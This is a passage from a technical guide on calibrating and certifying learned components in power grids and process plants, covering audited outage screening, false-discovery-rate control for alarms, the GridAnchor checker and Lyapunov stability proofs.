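All the grids were simulated, and Manoharan assigned the line ratings. The last test used an optimiser as the controller, and the study leaves tests with a learned controller to future work. The guarantee covers thermal overloads but not voltage limits. The study also excludes outages that split the network, which were about 5 per cent of outages on the 300-node grid. Counting them as unsafe did not push the result over the budget. The full calculation must also be correct, because an error in the network model would affect both the audit and the final checks.

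More fundamentally, the guarantee limits only the rate of unsafe outages. A 15 per cent budget allows up to 150 in every 1,000 outages below the threshold, whereas N-1 security allows none. If the audit covers a fifth of the skipped group, the bound for the unchecked outages rises to 15/0.8, or 18.75 per cent. Manoharan presents the method as a triage tool, not a substitute for a full check where the rules require one, and suggests always checking the outages with the worst consequences.

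The 90 per cent confidence also applies to each decision separately. An operator who makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day, and about 29 of them could exceed the budget. For 90 per cent confidence in the whole day, each audit would need at least 50 safe outages below the threshold instead of 15. The time saved may not justify this on a small network. A full check of the 300-node grid takes about three seconds, and the audited method takes 0.8. The saving matters more for a large network, or for a controller that tries many actions before choosing one.

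Audits work here because a computer can find the true answer immediately. They could also work for an alarm system if engineers inspect a random sample of readings. But a reserve forecaster can't audit tomorrow's imbalance today, so it has to rely on the other methods and on monitoring.

### What to watch and when to recalibrate

When operators know that something has changed, they should recalibrate without waiting for a miss. Such changes include retraining the forecaster, installing a new controller, connecting a large load and replacing the input sensors. Retraining makes the old scores invalid at once, because they measure the errors of a model that is no longer in use. Engineers can recompute them by running the new model on past data that it was not trained on. After a change in the plant, engineers have to wait for new data. For a 99 per cent target, collecting the minimum of 99 scores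 takes about two days, and collecting 999 takes three weeks. Until they have enough scores, a larger conventional reserve is safer than the old threshold.

The operator can check for unannounced changes by counting misses. At 99 per cent coverage, 1,000 half-hours should contain about 10. If misses are independent, the chance of 19 or more is below 1 per cent, so a count that high is a good reason to recalibrate. Repeating this check every three weeks still gives about an 11 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Misses in a storm are not independent, and a single bad day can produce 19. The operator should also count the separate days on which misses occur, and keep a separate tally for storms and cold spells.

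Some warning signs appear before the outcomes are known. If the forecast temperature or wind speed is outside the range in the calibration set, the calibration data don't support the coverage figure for that day, and the engineers should set the reserve another way. With weighted scores, a sharp fall in the effective sample size is the same warning sign. With adaptive conformal inference, the operator should watch αₜ and how often the range reaches the cap on reserves, because the long-run bound no longer applies once the cap takes effect. For audited screening, a rising share of full calculations means that the fast estimate is getting worse at the current operating points, even if the rate of unsafe outages is still within the budget.

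## Controlling the share of false alarms

Conformal methods can also calibrate alarms, but this is difficult because faults are rare. If 10 of a water company's 1,000 sensors are faulty and its detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the healthy ones, the engineers get about 10 false alarms and at most 10 true ones.

Detectors often look much better in tests than they would in a real plant, because the test data contain many more faults. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026) tested an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings and gives a high anomaly score to readings it reproduces badly. It caught 73 per cent of anomalies and wrongly flagged 1.1 per cent of normal readings, and 96 per cent of its alarms were true. These figures imply that about 27 per cent of the test data were anomalous. If 1 per cent of readings were anomalous, only 39 per cent of its alarms would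 be true. If 1 in 1,000 were anomalous, only 6 per cent would be.

### Alarm floods

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, a pipe released 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, lists several causes, including a shut valve that the control system showed as open and so many alarms that the operators responded less effectively. HPOG's *Alarm handling* reports that operators at the Longford gas plant in Australia had 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident. It warns that operators who face as few as 10 alarms a minute in an emergency will soon abandon the alarm list.

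The main standards for alarm systems in process plants are the American ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, an industry guide whose fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects targets from these documents:

- about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator console, because an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, act and see the effect;
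- at most 10 alarms in any ten minutes;
- less than 1 per cent of the time in an alarm flood, which begins when more than 10 alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below 5.

After the fatal 2022 fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Ohio, the US Chemical Safety Board recommended that ISA-18.2 also set targets for individual alarm floods, including their length and peak rate (CSB, *Recommendation Status Change Summary*).

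Learned detectors can use up this allowance with false alarms alone. *DAICS* (2020) tested one on data from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant built for research in Singapore. The detector raised 645 false alarms, which would have required an operator to step in 6.6 times an hour. The target of one alarm every ten minutes allows six an hour in total.

The targets limit the number of alarms, whereas false discovery rate (FDR) control limits the share that are false. In a flood of 1,000 alarms, 50 false ones make up only 5 per cent. When a pump fails and pushes hundreds of readings out of range, most of the alarms are true, so FDR control would not prevent the flood. A statistically true alarm can also be a nuisance. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as a signal of a condition "requiring a timely response", and many unusual readings do not need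 one.

Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* raises a further doubt about whether reducing the share of false alarms helps operators. In its experiment, people had to pick out relevant alarms, which made up 2, 6 or 10 per cent of the total and arrived every 1, 4 or 8 seconds. The rate affected how many they detected, but the share did not. However, at least 90 per cent of alarms were irrelevant in every condition, while FDR control with an error budget α of 0.1 aims for at most 10 per cent. The experiment therefore does not show whether such a large reduction would help.

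### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

An obvious response to false alarms is to lower the permitted error rate for each sensor. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that this also suppresses real anomalies. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead sets the threshold using all the readings in a scan, so that it is looser when many readings look abnormal:

1. Compute a conformal p-value for each of the m readings.
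2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m.
4. Raise an alarm for the k readings with the smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, raise none.

The table shows an example scan of ten sensors with 999 calibration scores and an α of 0.1. The last column gives the limits for the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, a stricter version for readings that depend on each other in unknown ways.

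| Rank k | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit, k × 0.01 | Within the limit? | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.010 | yes | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.020 | yes | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.030 | no | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.040 | yes | 0.0137 |
| 5 | 0.120 | 0.050 | no | 0.0171 |
| 6–10 | 0.280 or more | 0.060 to 0.100 | no | 0.0205 to 0.0341 |

The largest k that qualifies is 4, so four sensors raise an alarm. They include the third, even though its p-value is above its own limit.

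The limits follow from an estimate of the share of false alarms. If all ten sensors were healthy, about 10 × 0.04, or 0.4, of them would have a p-value of 0.04 or less. Four sensors do, so the estimated share is 0.4/4, or 10 per cent. The procedure picks the loosest threshold at which this estimate does not exceed α.

For independent p-values, the FDR is at most π₀α, where π₀ is the share of readings that are normal. If 990 of 1,000 sensor readings are normal, this bound is 0.99α. Storey's correction estimates π₀ and raises the p-value thresholds to bring the FDR closer to α. Bates and colleagues proved that it still controls the FDR for conformal p-values, but it makes almost no difference in a plant with so few faults.

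### When readings depend on each other

Conformal p-values from one scan are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new reading ranks too high and all the p-values are too small. For two normal readings and n calibration scores, the correlation between the p-values is 1/(n + 2).

Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR despite this dependence, because the p-values have a property called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Roughly, a higher p-value for one normal reading can make higher p-values for the others more likely, but not less likely. Benjamini and Yekutieli had shown in 2001 that the procedure controls the FDR under this condition.

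Other tests are less robust. Fisher's method combines all the p-values into one test of whether the plant has any fault. With three times as many new readings as calibration readings, a Fisher test designed for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has an actual rate of about 20.5 per cent.

The proof by Bates and colleagues also requires the normal readings to be independent of each other and of the calibration data. Readings in a water network often are not. Pressure readings from two sensors on one pipe rise and fall together, which may be compatible with PRDS. But when a valve diverts water from one pipe to another, one flow reading rises as the other falls, and PRDS may not hold.

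Benjamini and Yekutieli's own procedure works for any dependence. It divides every limit by a harmonic sum:

H_m = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

This factor is roughly the natural logarithm of m plus 0.58. For ten sensors it is 2.93, and applying the correction reduces the alarms in the example from four to one. For 1,000 sensors it is 7.49, so without the correction, the proved bound on the expected share of false alarms at an α of 0.1 would be about 75 per cent. Only contrived forms of dependence reach this bound, and the uncorrected procedure often stays near its target in practice. But a supplier who skips the correction without showing that PRDS holds is relying on experience rather than proof that the procedure will meet its target.

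The correction does not fix p-values that are individually wrong, for example because normal operation has changed with the season. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems via Conformal Deep Autoencoder*, combine an autoencoder with conformal prediction to guarantee a false-alarm rate, and adjust the alarm threshold over time to handle such changes. However, they describe the improvement from this adjustment as empirical.

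### How much calibration data an alarm needs

With n calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). If only one of m sensors is faulty, its p-value has to meet the limit for k = 1, which is α/m under Benjamini–Hochberg and α/(m · H_m) under Benjamini–Yekutieli. A lone alarm is therefore possible only if:

- n + 1 ≥ m/α under Benjamini–Hochberg;
- n + 1 ≥ m · H_m/α under Benjamini–Yekutieli.

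The table gives the minimum for an α of 0.1.

| Readings in a scan | H_m | Scores needed, Benjamini–Hochberg | Scores needed, Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | 99 | 292 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 999 | 5,187 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 9,999 | 74,854 |
| 10,000 | 9.79 | 99,999 | 978,760 |

With fewer scores, the detector cannot raise a lone alarm, however extreme the reading. A sensor that reports once a minute takes a week to collect 9,999 scores and 52 days to collect 74,854. Pooling scores from many sensors is faster, but the sensors must then be exchangeable, and a flow meter and a pressure gauge may not be. Detecting several simultaneous faults takes fewer scores. If ten of 1,000 sensors fail together, 999 scores are enough under Benjamini–Hochberg, provided all ten readings score higher than every calibration score.

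Even when these minimums are met, the error rate for a particular calibration set is uncertain because the guarantee, like the one for coverage, is an average over possible calibration sets. If a detector alarms only when a reading scores above the entire calibration set, its actual false-positive rate is more than double the nominal rate for about 13 per cent of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least 90 per cent of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration scores, the adjustment raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. With the adjustment, a lone alarm among 1,000 sensors needs about 46,000 calibration scores instead of 9,999.

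The calibration set must also be free of faults. With 9,999 calibration scores and 1,000 sensors, a lone faulty reading raises an alarm only if it scores higher than every calibration reading. A single unnoticed fault in the calibration set can therefore block the alarm for any milder fault that occurs alone. Engineers can remove the most suspicious readings, and Chandra and colleagues trim the calibration data in their traffic system. But if some of the removed readings were normal, the p-values become too small and the FDR guarantee no longer holds.

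### Missed faults need a separate bound

The FDR does not count missed faults. Engineers can meet any limit on false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector then usually finds fewer anomalies, as *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation* (2021) points out. Calibration also does not make the detector better at telling faults from normal operation, as *Another Fit Bites the Dust* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2025) stresses for anomaly detection in particle physics.

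Engineers need examples of faults to bound the miss rate. The rank argument from split conformal prediction also applies to fault scores. If engineers have scores from 19 faults and set the alarm threshold at the lowest, a new fault that is exchangeable with those 19 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below the threshold. To be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 5 per cent, they need 59 independent examples.

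Such a bound holds only for faults like the examples used to calibrate it. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) tested a detector on data from SWaT and two other industrial testbeds. The detector caught 97.2 per cent of single-point attacks but 91.7 per cent of coordinated attacks on several points. An operator who had used single-point attacks to calibrate a 5 per cent limit on misses would have missed more than 8 per cent of the coordinated attacks.

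A threshold low enough to catch the required share of faults may be too low to keep false alarms within the allowed limit. No calibration of the threshold can then meet both requirements, because the scores of healthy and faulty equipment overlap. One solution is to let people decide the unclear cases. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) uses two thresholds. Images that score below the lower threshold count as normal, those above the upper threshold raise an alarm, and those in between go to an expert.

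The method tests many pairs of thresholds on labelled calibration images. It keeps the pairs that hold a chosen risk, such as the false-positive rate, at or below α with a stated confidence, after correcting for the number of pairs tested. It then picks the one with the lowest sum of miss rate, false-positive rate and share of images sent to experts. If no pair passes, every image goes to an expert.

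Estievenart and colleagues applied this approach to more than 31,000 infrared images from two operating solar plants, whose receivers can suffer blocked tubes and metal fatigue. They note that the plants' experts do not know all possible failure types in advance, so the labelled examples cannot support a bound for new types. The images were also taken one to five minutes apart and follow a strong daily pattern, which conflicts with the assumption that the calibration data are independent.

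### False alarms in a healthy plant

When the plant has no fault, every alarm is false. The false share of a scan's alarms is then 1 if there are any alarms and 0 if there are none, so the FDR is the probability of at least one alarm. An operator who scans every minute with an α of 0.05 can expect up to 1,440 × 0.05 = 72 scans with false alarms each day.

The share of false alarms over a whole day can therefore be far above α. Suppose one sensor is faulty for ten minutes and raises an alarm in each of them. With about 72 false alarms in the rest of the day, 88 per cent of the day's alarms are false, although each scan satisfies the guarantee. An operator could limit false alarms to one minute a day by setting α to 1/1,440, but with 1,000 sensors, raising an alarm on only one of them would then require about 1.44 million calibration scores.

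#### Online control of the false discovery rate

Online FDR methods treat all tests over time as one sequence and bound the expected share of false alarms among all alarms so far. In alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008, the detector starts with a budget. Each test uses some of the budget, and each alarm adds some back.

If the plant stays healthy, an FDR of 5 per cent for the whole sequence means at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm. For independent tests, this is possible only if the thresholds add up to no more than about 0.05. A plant with 1,000 sensors makes 1.44 million tests a day, so even if it used the whole 0.05 on the first day, the average threshold would be only 0.000000035. A conformal p-value that small requires about 29 million calibration scores. After a long period without alarms, the detector can hardly raise one, which is a serious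 weakness in a plant where faults are rare.

Later methods make the budget last longer. SAFFRON uses none of the budget on tests with fairly small p-values. Decaying-memory methods give less weight to old tests and alarms, so the detector regains its sensitivity. The guarantee then mainly covers recent alarms, and a healthy plant will again have occasional false alarms. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) draws on this work.

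#### E-values

An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 when the reading is normal. A normal reading therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of an e-value of 20 or more. Engineers can convert a p-value into an e-value with the formula 1/(2√p), which turns 0.001 into 15.8.

Wang and Ramdas (2022) adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. Their version raises an alarm for the k largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(kα). It controls the FDR under any dependence, without the harmonic sum. But with 1,000 sensors and an α of 0.05, a lone alarm requires an e-value of at least 20,000. A single reading reaches this only if its p-value is below about one in a billion.

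E-values are more useful when engineers multiply them across successive readings from the same sensor. If each e-value averages at most 1 regardless of the earlier readings, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With 999 calibration scores, four or five consecutive readings that rank above all of them are enough for the product to reach 20,000. Benjamini–Hochberg could raise the same alarm after one reading, but it would need 19,999 calibration scores.

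Multiplying the evidence from successive readings is valid if each reading joins the calibration set after its test and all normal readings are exchangeable. Readings taken a minute apart are seldom exchangeable. If a harmless change in demand keeps a pressure high for five minutes, the product counts one piece of evidence five times.

Another drawback is that the product shrinks during normal operation, by about 18 per cent per reading with this formula. After one normal day it would be about 10⁻¹²¹, and no realistic fault could bring it back up to 20,000. Engineers can restart it every midnight. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5 per cent a day, which means false alarms on average on at most about 18 days a year, compared with 72 minutes of false alarms every day. But if a sensor fails at noon, it takes at least 50 extra minutes of extreme readings to reverse the morning's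 shrinkage.

A better solution is to start a new product every minute and alarm when the sum of all running products reaches a threshold c. For one sensor, the average time to the first false alarm is at least c minutes. With 1,000 healthy sensors and a c of 1.44 million, the plant runs for at least a day on average before a false alarm, and a fault has to produce about six extreme readings in a row to trigger an alarm. This method bounds the rate of false alarms, not their share, so engineers can compare the bound directly with the targets in ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191.

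### GridAnchor

*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) tests conformal p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on a simulated rural electricity network with 97 medium-voltage nodes. Three learned components run the network in 15-minute steps. A forecaster predicts the load and renewable output at each node, and an estimator calculates the voltages. A small language model then sets how much to charge or discharge the batteries and how much renewable output to curtail.

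GridAnchor checks about 300 numerical claims from these components at each step, before any action reaches the network. It compares the claims with each other, with meter readings and with a simplified model of the power flow. A neural network converts the discrepancies into a score for each claim. GridAnchor turns the scores into conformal p-values, calibrated separately for six types of claim, and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with an α of 0.1 to decide which claims to flag. It replaces each flagged claim with a trusted value and reruns the downstream components. If the language model's output still looks wrong, GridAnchor changes the action just enough to keep the predicted voltages within their limits.

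The calibration data cover 39 days, or 3,744 steps. Even a type of claim made only once per step would have enough scores for a lone alarm, which needs about 3,000. With the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, a lone alarm would need nearly 20,000. Bahi and Masrur did not use that procedure, although claims about the same network at the same moment are clearly dependent. They call the independence in their proof an idealisation and rely on measured error rates instead.

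#### False alarms with and without errors present

To measure those rates, they injected errors such as wrong units, reversed signs, outdated data and slow drifts. A claim counted as wrong if it differed from the true value by more than a tolerance, which for voltage estimates was 1 per cent of nominal voltage.

| Steps | Correct claims flagged when tested singly at 5% | FDR with α = 10% |
|---|---|---|
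| Without an injected error | 5.07% | 10.7% |
| With an error | 16.74% | 46.8% |
| All | 7.42% | 18.1% |

On steps without an injected error, the false-alarm rate was also close to its target at 1 per cent (1.17) and 10 per cent (9.96), and was never more than 0.17 points away. Every flag on these steps is false, so an FDR of 10.7 per cent means about 10 of the 96 steps in a normal day have a false alarm.

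The guarantee failed when an error was present. A wrong voltage estimate also creates discrepancies for the correct claims that GridAnchor compares with it. The scores of these correct claims are no longer exchangeable with scores from normal steps, and their p-values are too small. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction would not fix these p-values, because it requires each p-value to be valid by itself.

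On steps with at least one flag, an average of 85 per cent of the flagged claims were false. The overall FDR was only 18.1 per cent because it counts the many steps without flags as zero. A buyer should therefore ask for the average false share on steps with flags, alongside the FDR. The procedure still greatly reduced the FDR. When Bahi and Masrur instead tested each claim separately at 10 per cent, the FDR in one run rose from 19.0 to 98.4 per cent.

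#### Comparison with simpler checks

Bahi and Masrur measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that ranks every wrong message above every correct one. GridAnchor scored 0.846 and an autoencoder 0.837. A simpler consistency check scored highest, at 0.874. It repeats each forecast and estimate with five separately trained models, asks the language model five times, and ignores differences within the tolerance. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the consistency check caught 86.2 per cent of wrong messages and GridAnchor caught 81.4 per cent. Neither difference in area was statistically clear. GridAnchor did better on voltages and control actions, which the laws of power flow constrain, while the consistency check did better on forecasts.

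GridAnchor missed most errors that left no trace in the measurements taken at the same step. It flagged only 26.9 per cent of the forecaster's own errors about the load at a node. It was also poor at detecting slow drifts and old messages that were still consistent with each other. FDR control does not limit the number of such misses.

In 16 simulated days of operation with injected errors, GridAnchor kept every node within its voltage limits. Without protection, voltages were outside the limits in 0.07 per cent of cases, counting each node at each time step as one case. Two simpler detectors with the same correction steps reduced this to 0.0002 per cent, so the corrections seem to have mattered more than the choice of detector. A safety filter that adjusted every unsafe action, without a detector, also prevented every violation, but it curtailed 50 megawatt-hours of renewable output, compared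 with 33 for GridAnchor, and could not identify for the operator which component had failed.

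## Proving that a learned controller keeps the system stable

A Lyapunov certificate proves that the network settles after a disturbance. GridAnchor adjusts individual control actions to keep the predicted voltages within their limits, but it does not provide this proof.

### Lyapunov's theorem and the region of attraction

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the theory in 1892. Let the plant and its controller together follow the equation dx/dt = f(x), and let x* be an equilibrium, a state where f(x*) = 0. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, state the theorem for a set S that contains x* and that no trajectory leaves. Suppose that a smooth function V meets the same conditions as before, with its rate of change written out:

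V(x*) = 0, while V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for every other state x in S

If S is also closed and bounded, every trajectory that starts in S converges to x*, so S is part of the region of attraction, though usually not all of it. The theorem is useful because engineers can calculate the rate ∇V(x) · f(x) at any state without solving the equations of motion.

The condition that no trajectory leaves S is easy to overlook. Suppose engineers have checked that V falls everywhere in a box around x*. A trajectory that starts near the edge can leave the box while V is still falling, and the engineers have not checked whether V keeps falling outside it. The usual remedy is to use a level set, which contains the states around x* where V is at most some value c. If c is lower than every value of V on the edge of the box, a trajectory that starts in the level set cannot reach the edge, because V would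 have to rise. The proof then covers only the part of the box inside the level set.

A controller that acts in steps needs a further precaution because the state could jump over the edge of the box. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) surround the box with a ring that contains every outside state the plant can reach from the box in one step. They choose c below the smallest value of V in the ring.

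### One generator on a large grid

Consider a generator connected to a grid so large that the grid's own frequency stays constant. Its state consists of δ, the angle by which its voltage leads the grid's, and ω, its frequency deviation in radians per second:

dδ/dt = ω

M · dω/dt = P − Pmax · sin δ − D · ω − u(ω)

P is the power from the turbine, and Pmax · sin δ is the power that flows into the grid. M and D are inertia and damping, as in the swing equation. The learned controller withdraws power u(ω), for example by charging a battery at the same site. All powers are fractions of the generator's rating.

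Let P be 0.5 and Pmax be 1. At an equilibrium, ω is zero and sin δ is 0.5, so δ is 30 or 150 degrees. If the angle rises slightly above 30 degrees, more power flows out and the generator slows down again. If it rises slightly above 150 degrees, less power flows out and the generator accelerates away from the equilibrium. The desired angle δ* is therefore 30 degrees.

The energy of the generator is:

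V = ½Mω² − P(δ − δ*) − Pmax(cos δ − cos δ*)

The first term is kinetic energy. The others are potential energy, like the height of a ball in a valley whose lowest point is at δ*. The rate of change of V follows from the two equations of motion:

dV/dt = ω · (P − Pmax · sin δ − D · ω − u(ω)) − P · ω + Pmax · sin δ · ω = −Dω² − ω · u(ω)

The terms with P and Pmax cancel, so V can never rise if u(ω) always has the same sign as ω. This is the only condition on u, so a neural network with a million weights that satisfies it is as easy to certify as a linear controller.

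The theorem requires V to fall at every state except x*, but its rate of change is zero whenever ω is zero, even at the wrong angle. LaSalle's invariance principle covers this case, because a trajectory can stay at ω = 0 only where P equals Pmax · sin δ, and the only such point inside the valley is δ*. Cui and colleagues instead add a small term to V that makes it fall strictly, which also proves that the deviation shrinks exponentially.

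The rim of the valley is at 150 degrees, and its height is the critical energy:

V(150°, ω = 0) = −0.5 × 2.094 + 1.732 ≈ 0.685

Here 2.094 is the distance from 30 to 150 degrees in radians. If the angle starts between about −39 and 150 degrees and V starts below 0.685, the generator returns to 30 degrees. A generator that leaves this region can lose synchronism with the grid even though dV/dt is never positive in this example, so a stability proof needs a level set as well as the condition on dV/dt.

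The region that Cui and colleagues give for their controller limits the angles to 90 degrees but sets no limit on frequency. For a typical generator on a 50-hertz grid, the inertia coefficient M is about 0.032. If the generator starts at 80 degrees and runs 3 hertz too fast, its kinetic energy is about 5.7, and it passes the rim even if the controller withdraws the generator's full rated power. The largest level set that stays within 90 degrees has an energy of 0.342, half the critical value. An engineer who relies on the theorem should use such a level set instead of the stated region.

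#### What a measurement delay does

Suppose that the controller receives each measurement τ seconds late. The rate of change becomes:

dV/dt = −D · ω(t)² − ω(t) · u(ω(t − τ))

If the frequency deviation has changed sign since the measurement, the controller pushes the wrong way and adds energy. Let D be 0.006 and u(ω) be 0.06ω, which is close to the response of a conventional generator with a 5 per cent droop setting. Every small swing then dies out if there is no delay, but small swings grow if the delay exceeds about 0.27 seconds. Doubling the controller's slope reduces this limit to about 0.22 seconds.

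The neural network is the same in both cases and has the right sign everywhere, so a reviewer who examines only its weights will not find the problem. Inverters usually measure their local frequency faster than this, but a controller that gets its data over a communication network may not receive it that quickly.

### Building the condition into the network

On a grid with many generators, it is not enough for u(ω) to have the right sign. If a power station fails, the frequency first settles at a new, nonzero value ω*, and the controllers have to oppose deviations from ω*. Nobody knows ω* in advance, so they have to do this for every possible value. They do if u(ω) never decreases as ω rises, so Cui and colleagues require u to be monotonic and to pass through zero.

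The controller's response to frequency deviation is made of straight segments. Each neuron becomes active at a larger deviation than the one before and changes the slope from there on. Training adjusts the slopes, which the program keeps from becoming negative, and a final step clips the output to the inverter's limits. The controller is therefore monotonic whatever values training finds, so monotonicity needs no separate check.

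Cui and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid with 39 nodes and 10 generators, and also trained a network without the restriction. The unrestricted network's training error leveled off normally, but the network caused large oscillations in use. Each training run lasted only 2 seconds from randomly chosen starting states, so a low training error was weak evidence of stability. The restricted network also reached a lower training error, so in this test enforcing stability did not reduce performance.

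A similar argument applies to voltage. Engineers often describe a local distribution network by the linear model v = Xq + v₀, where v is the vector of voltages, q is the reactive power that the inverters inject, and X is a positive definite matrix that depends on the lines. If the inverters reduce their reactive power at the rates u(v), and the target voltages v* are attainable, then the function V = ½(v − v*)ᵀX⁻¹(v − v*) changes at the rate −(v − v*) · u(v). V falls if every inverter reduces its reactive power when its own voltage is too high and increases it when the voltage is too low.

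Real inverters update in steps, so the controller's slope also needs an upper limit. At a single node, each update with slope k multiplies the voltage error by 1 − Xk, so the error grows if Xk exceeds 2. A learned voltage controller needs both limits built into its structure.

This approach gives a proof that still holds after retraining and does not depend on the exact values of inertia and damping or on the grid's layout or size. But engineers must already know the plant's energy function, and the approach rules out controllers with a different structure, such as one that combines measurements from many nodes.

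### Training a controller and a certificate together

If nobody knows a Lyapunov function for the plant, engineers can train one. *Neural Lyapunov Control* by Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) is an early example. The usual procedure trains one network as the controller and another as V:

1. Train the controller to imitate a simple linear controller that works near x*.
2. Train both networks on sampled states, with a penalty wherever V is not positive or does not fall.
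3. Search for counterexamples by moving sampled states in the direction that makes V fall less, and add any that turn up to the training data.
4. When the search finds no more, run a verifier over the whole region. If it finds a counterexample, return to step 2.
5. Find the largest level set inside the verified region.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli avoid some of this work by using network structures that always keep V positive, so the verifier only has to check that V decreases. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) relaxes the other condition by letting V rise temporarily, as long as a weighted combination of its values over several steps decreases. This gave larger certified regions for a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, but verification took longer.

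Li and colleagues replace the linear controller with a preliminary training stage, which enlarges the training region as simulated trajectories explore it. Their tests on a cart that balances a pole, a plant with four state variables, show why the later steps are necessary. When they stopped after the preliminary stage, all the sampled trajectories returned to equilibrium, but the search found a counterexample in every run and no run passed formal verification. The controller may still have been stable, but V was not a valid certificate, and the sampled trajectories did not reveal this.

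This approach suits plants without a known energy function, and it produces an explicit region. The verification is the expensive part.

### Plants with random disturbances

Customers constantly switch appliances on and off, so a real grid never comes to rest at x*. For such plants, engineers can require V to fall on average. Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) train a controller and a nonnegative function V in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*. Whenever V is above a threshold, its expected value after the next step must be lower by at least a fixed amount. The plant then reaches, with probability 1, the states where V is below the threshold.

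Unlucky disturbances may push the plant out of the target region again. Let a be the highest value that V can reach in one step from below the threshold, and let b be the lowest value of V outside the target region, with b larger than a. The chance of leaving the target region is then at most a/b, because V is non-negative and falls on average, which makes a large rise unlikely. If a is 9 and b is 10, the chance of one departure is at most 90 per cent, and the chance of 50 is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 per cent. With probability 1, the plant therefore eventually stays in the target region for good.

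The method from Ansaripour and colleagues accounts for random disturbances, so it suits a noisy plant better than a certificate for a model without noise. However, the proof assumes that the disturbance at each step follows a known distribution and is independent of earlier ones. Wind gusts violate the independence assumption because they last longer than one control step. Ansaripour and colleagues tested the method on only two simulated control tasks.

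### How a verifier checks every state

A region contains infinitely many states, so a verifier has to check whole boxes of them at once. For each box, it calculates a lower bound on some quantity, such as the rate at which V falls, that holds for every state in the box. If the bound is positive, the box is verified. If not, the verifier splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part.

Suppose we want to prove that x² − x + 0.3 is positive for every x between 0 and 1. Its minimum is 0.05, but a crude bound that minimizes each term separately gives 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7, which is too low to prove the claim. The bound is loose because x² is smallest at x = 0, while −x is smallest at x = 1. Splitting the range into shorter intervals brings these two points closer together and tightens the bound. With 16 equal intervals, some bounds are still negative, but with 32 they are all positive,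 which completes the proof.

The same resolution needs 32², or 1,024, boxes with two variables and about 10¹⁵ with ten. Good verifiers avoid many of these boxes by splitting only where necessary and using tighter bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how one leading verifier uses sloping bounds instead of constant ones and processes tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. But the worst-case number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as the analysis in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) confirms for its own method.

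*Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026), which deals with railway power supplies, covers a region in another way. It checks a finite mesh of states, then uses a limit on how fast V and the plant's equations can change to extend the result to the states in between.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) builds the Lyapunov function V from ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. This makes V a surface of flat pieces, and the verifier can show that V is positive on a whole piece by checking only its corners. The slope of V is also constant on each piece, so the verifier only has to bound the plant's equations, not their product with a changing slope. Li and colleagues say such products are a main reason their own verification does not scale.

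### The largest verified systems

The table shows results from Li and colleagues and from Yarbrough and colleagues. The times for the pendulum, cart and drone cover verification only, while those for the robot arm and the epidemic model include training.

| System | State variables | Result | Region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Returns to a small set around equilibrium | Volume 2,946, against 488 for the best earlier method | 4 seconds |
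| Cart with pole | 4 | Returns to a small set around equilibrium | Volume 306, against 0.93 | 21 hours |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Never leaves one level set | V up to 0.2 | 58 hours |
| Robot arm with a learned controller | 4 | V falls throughout a box | Angles and speeds up to 0.39 | 53 minutes |
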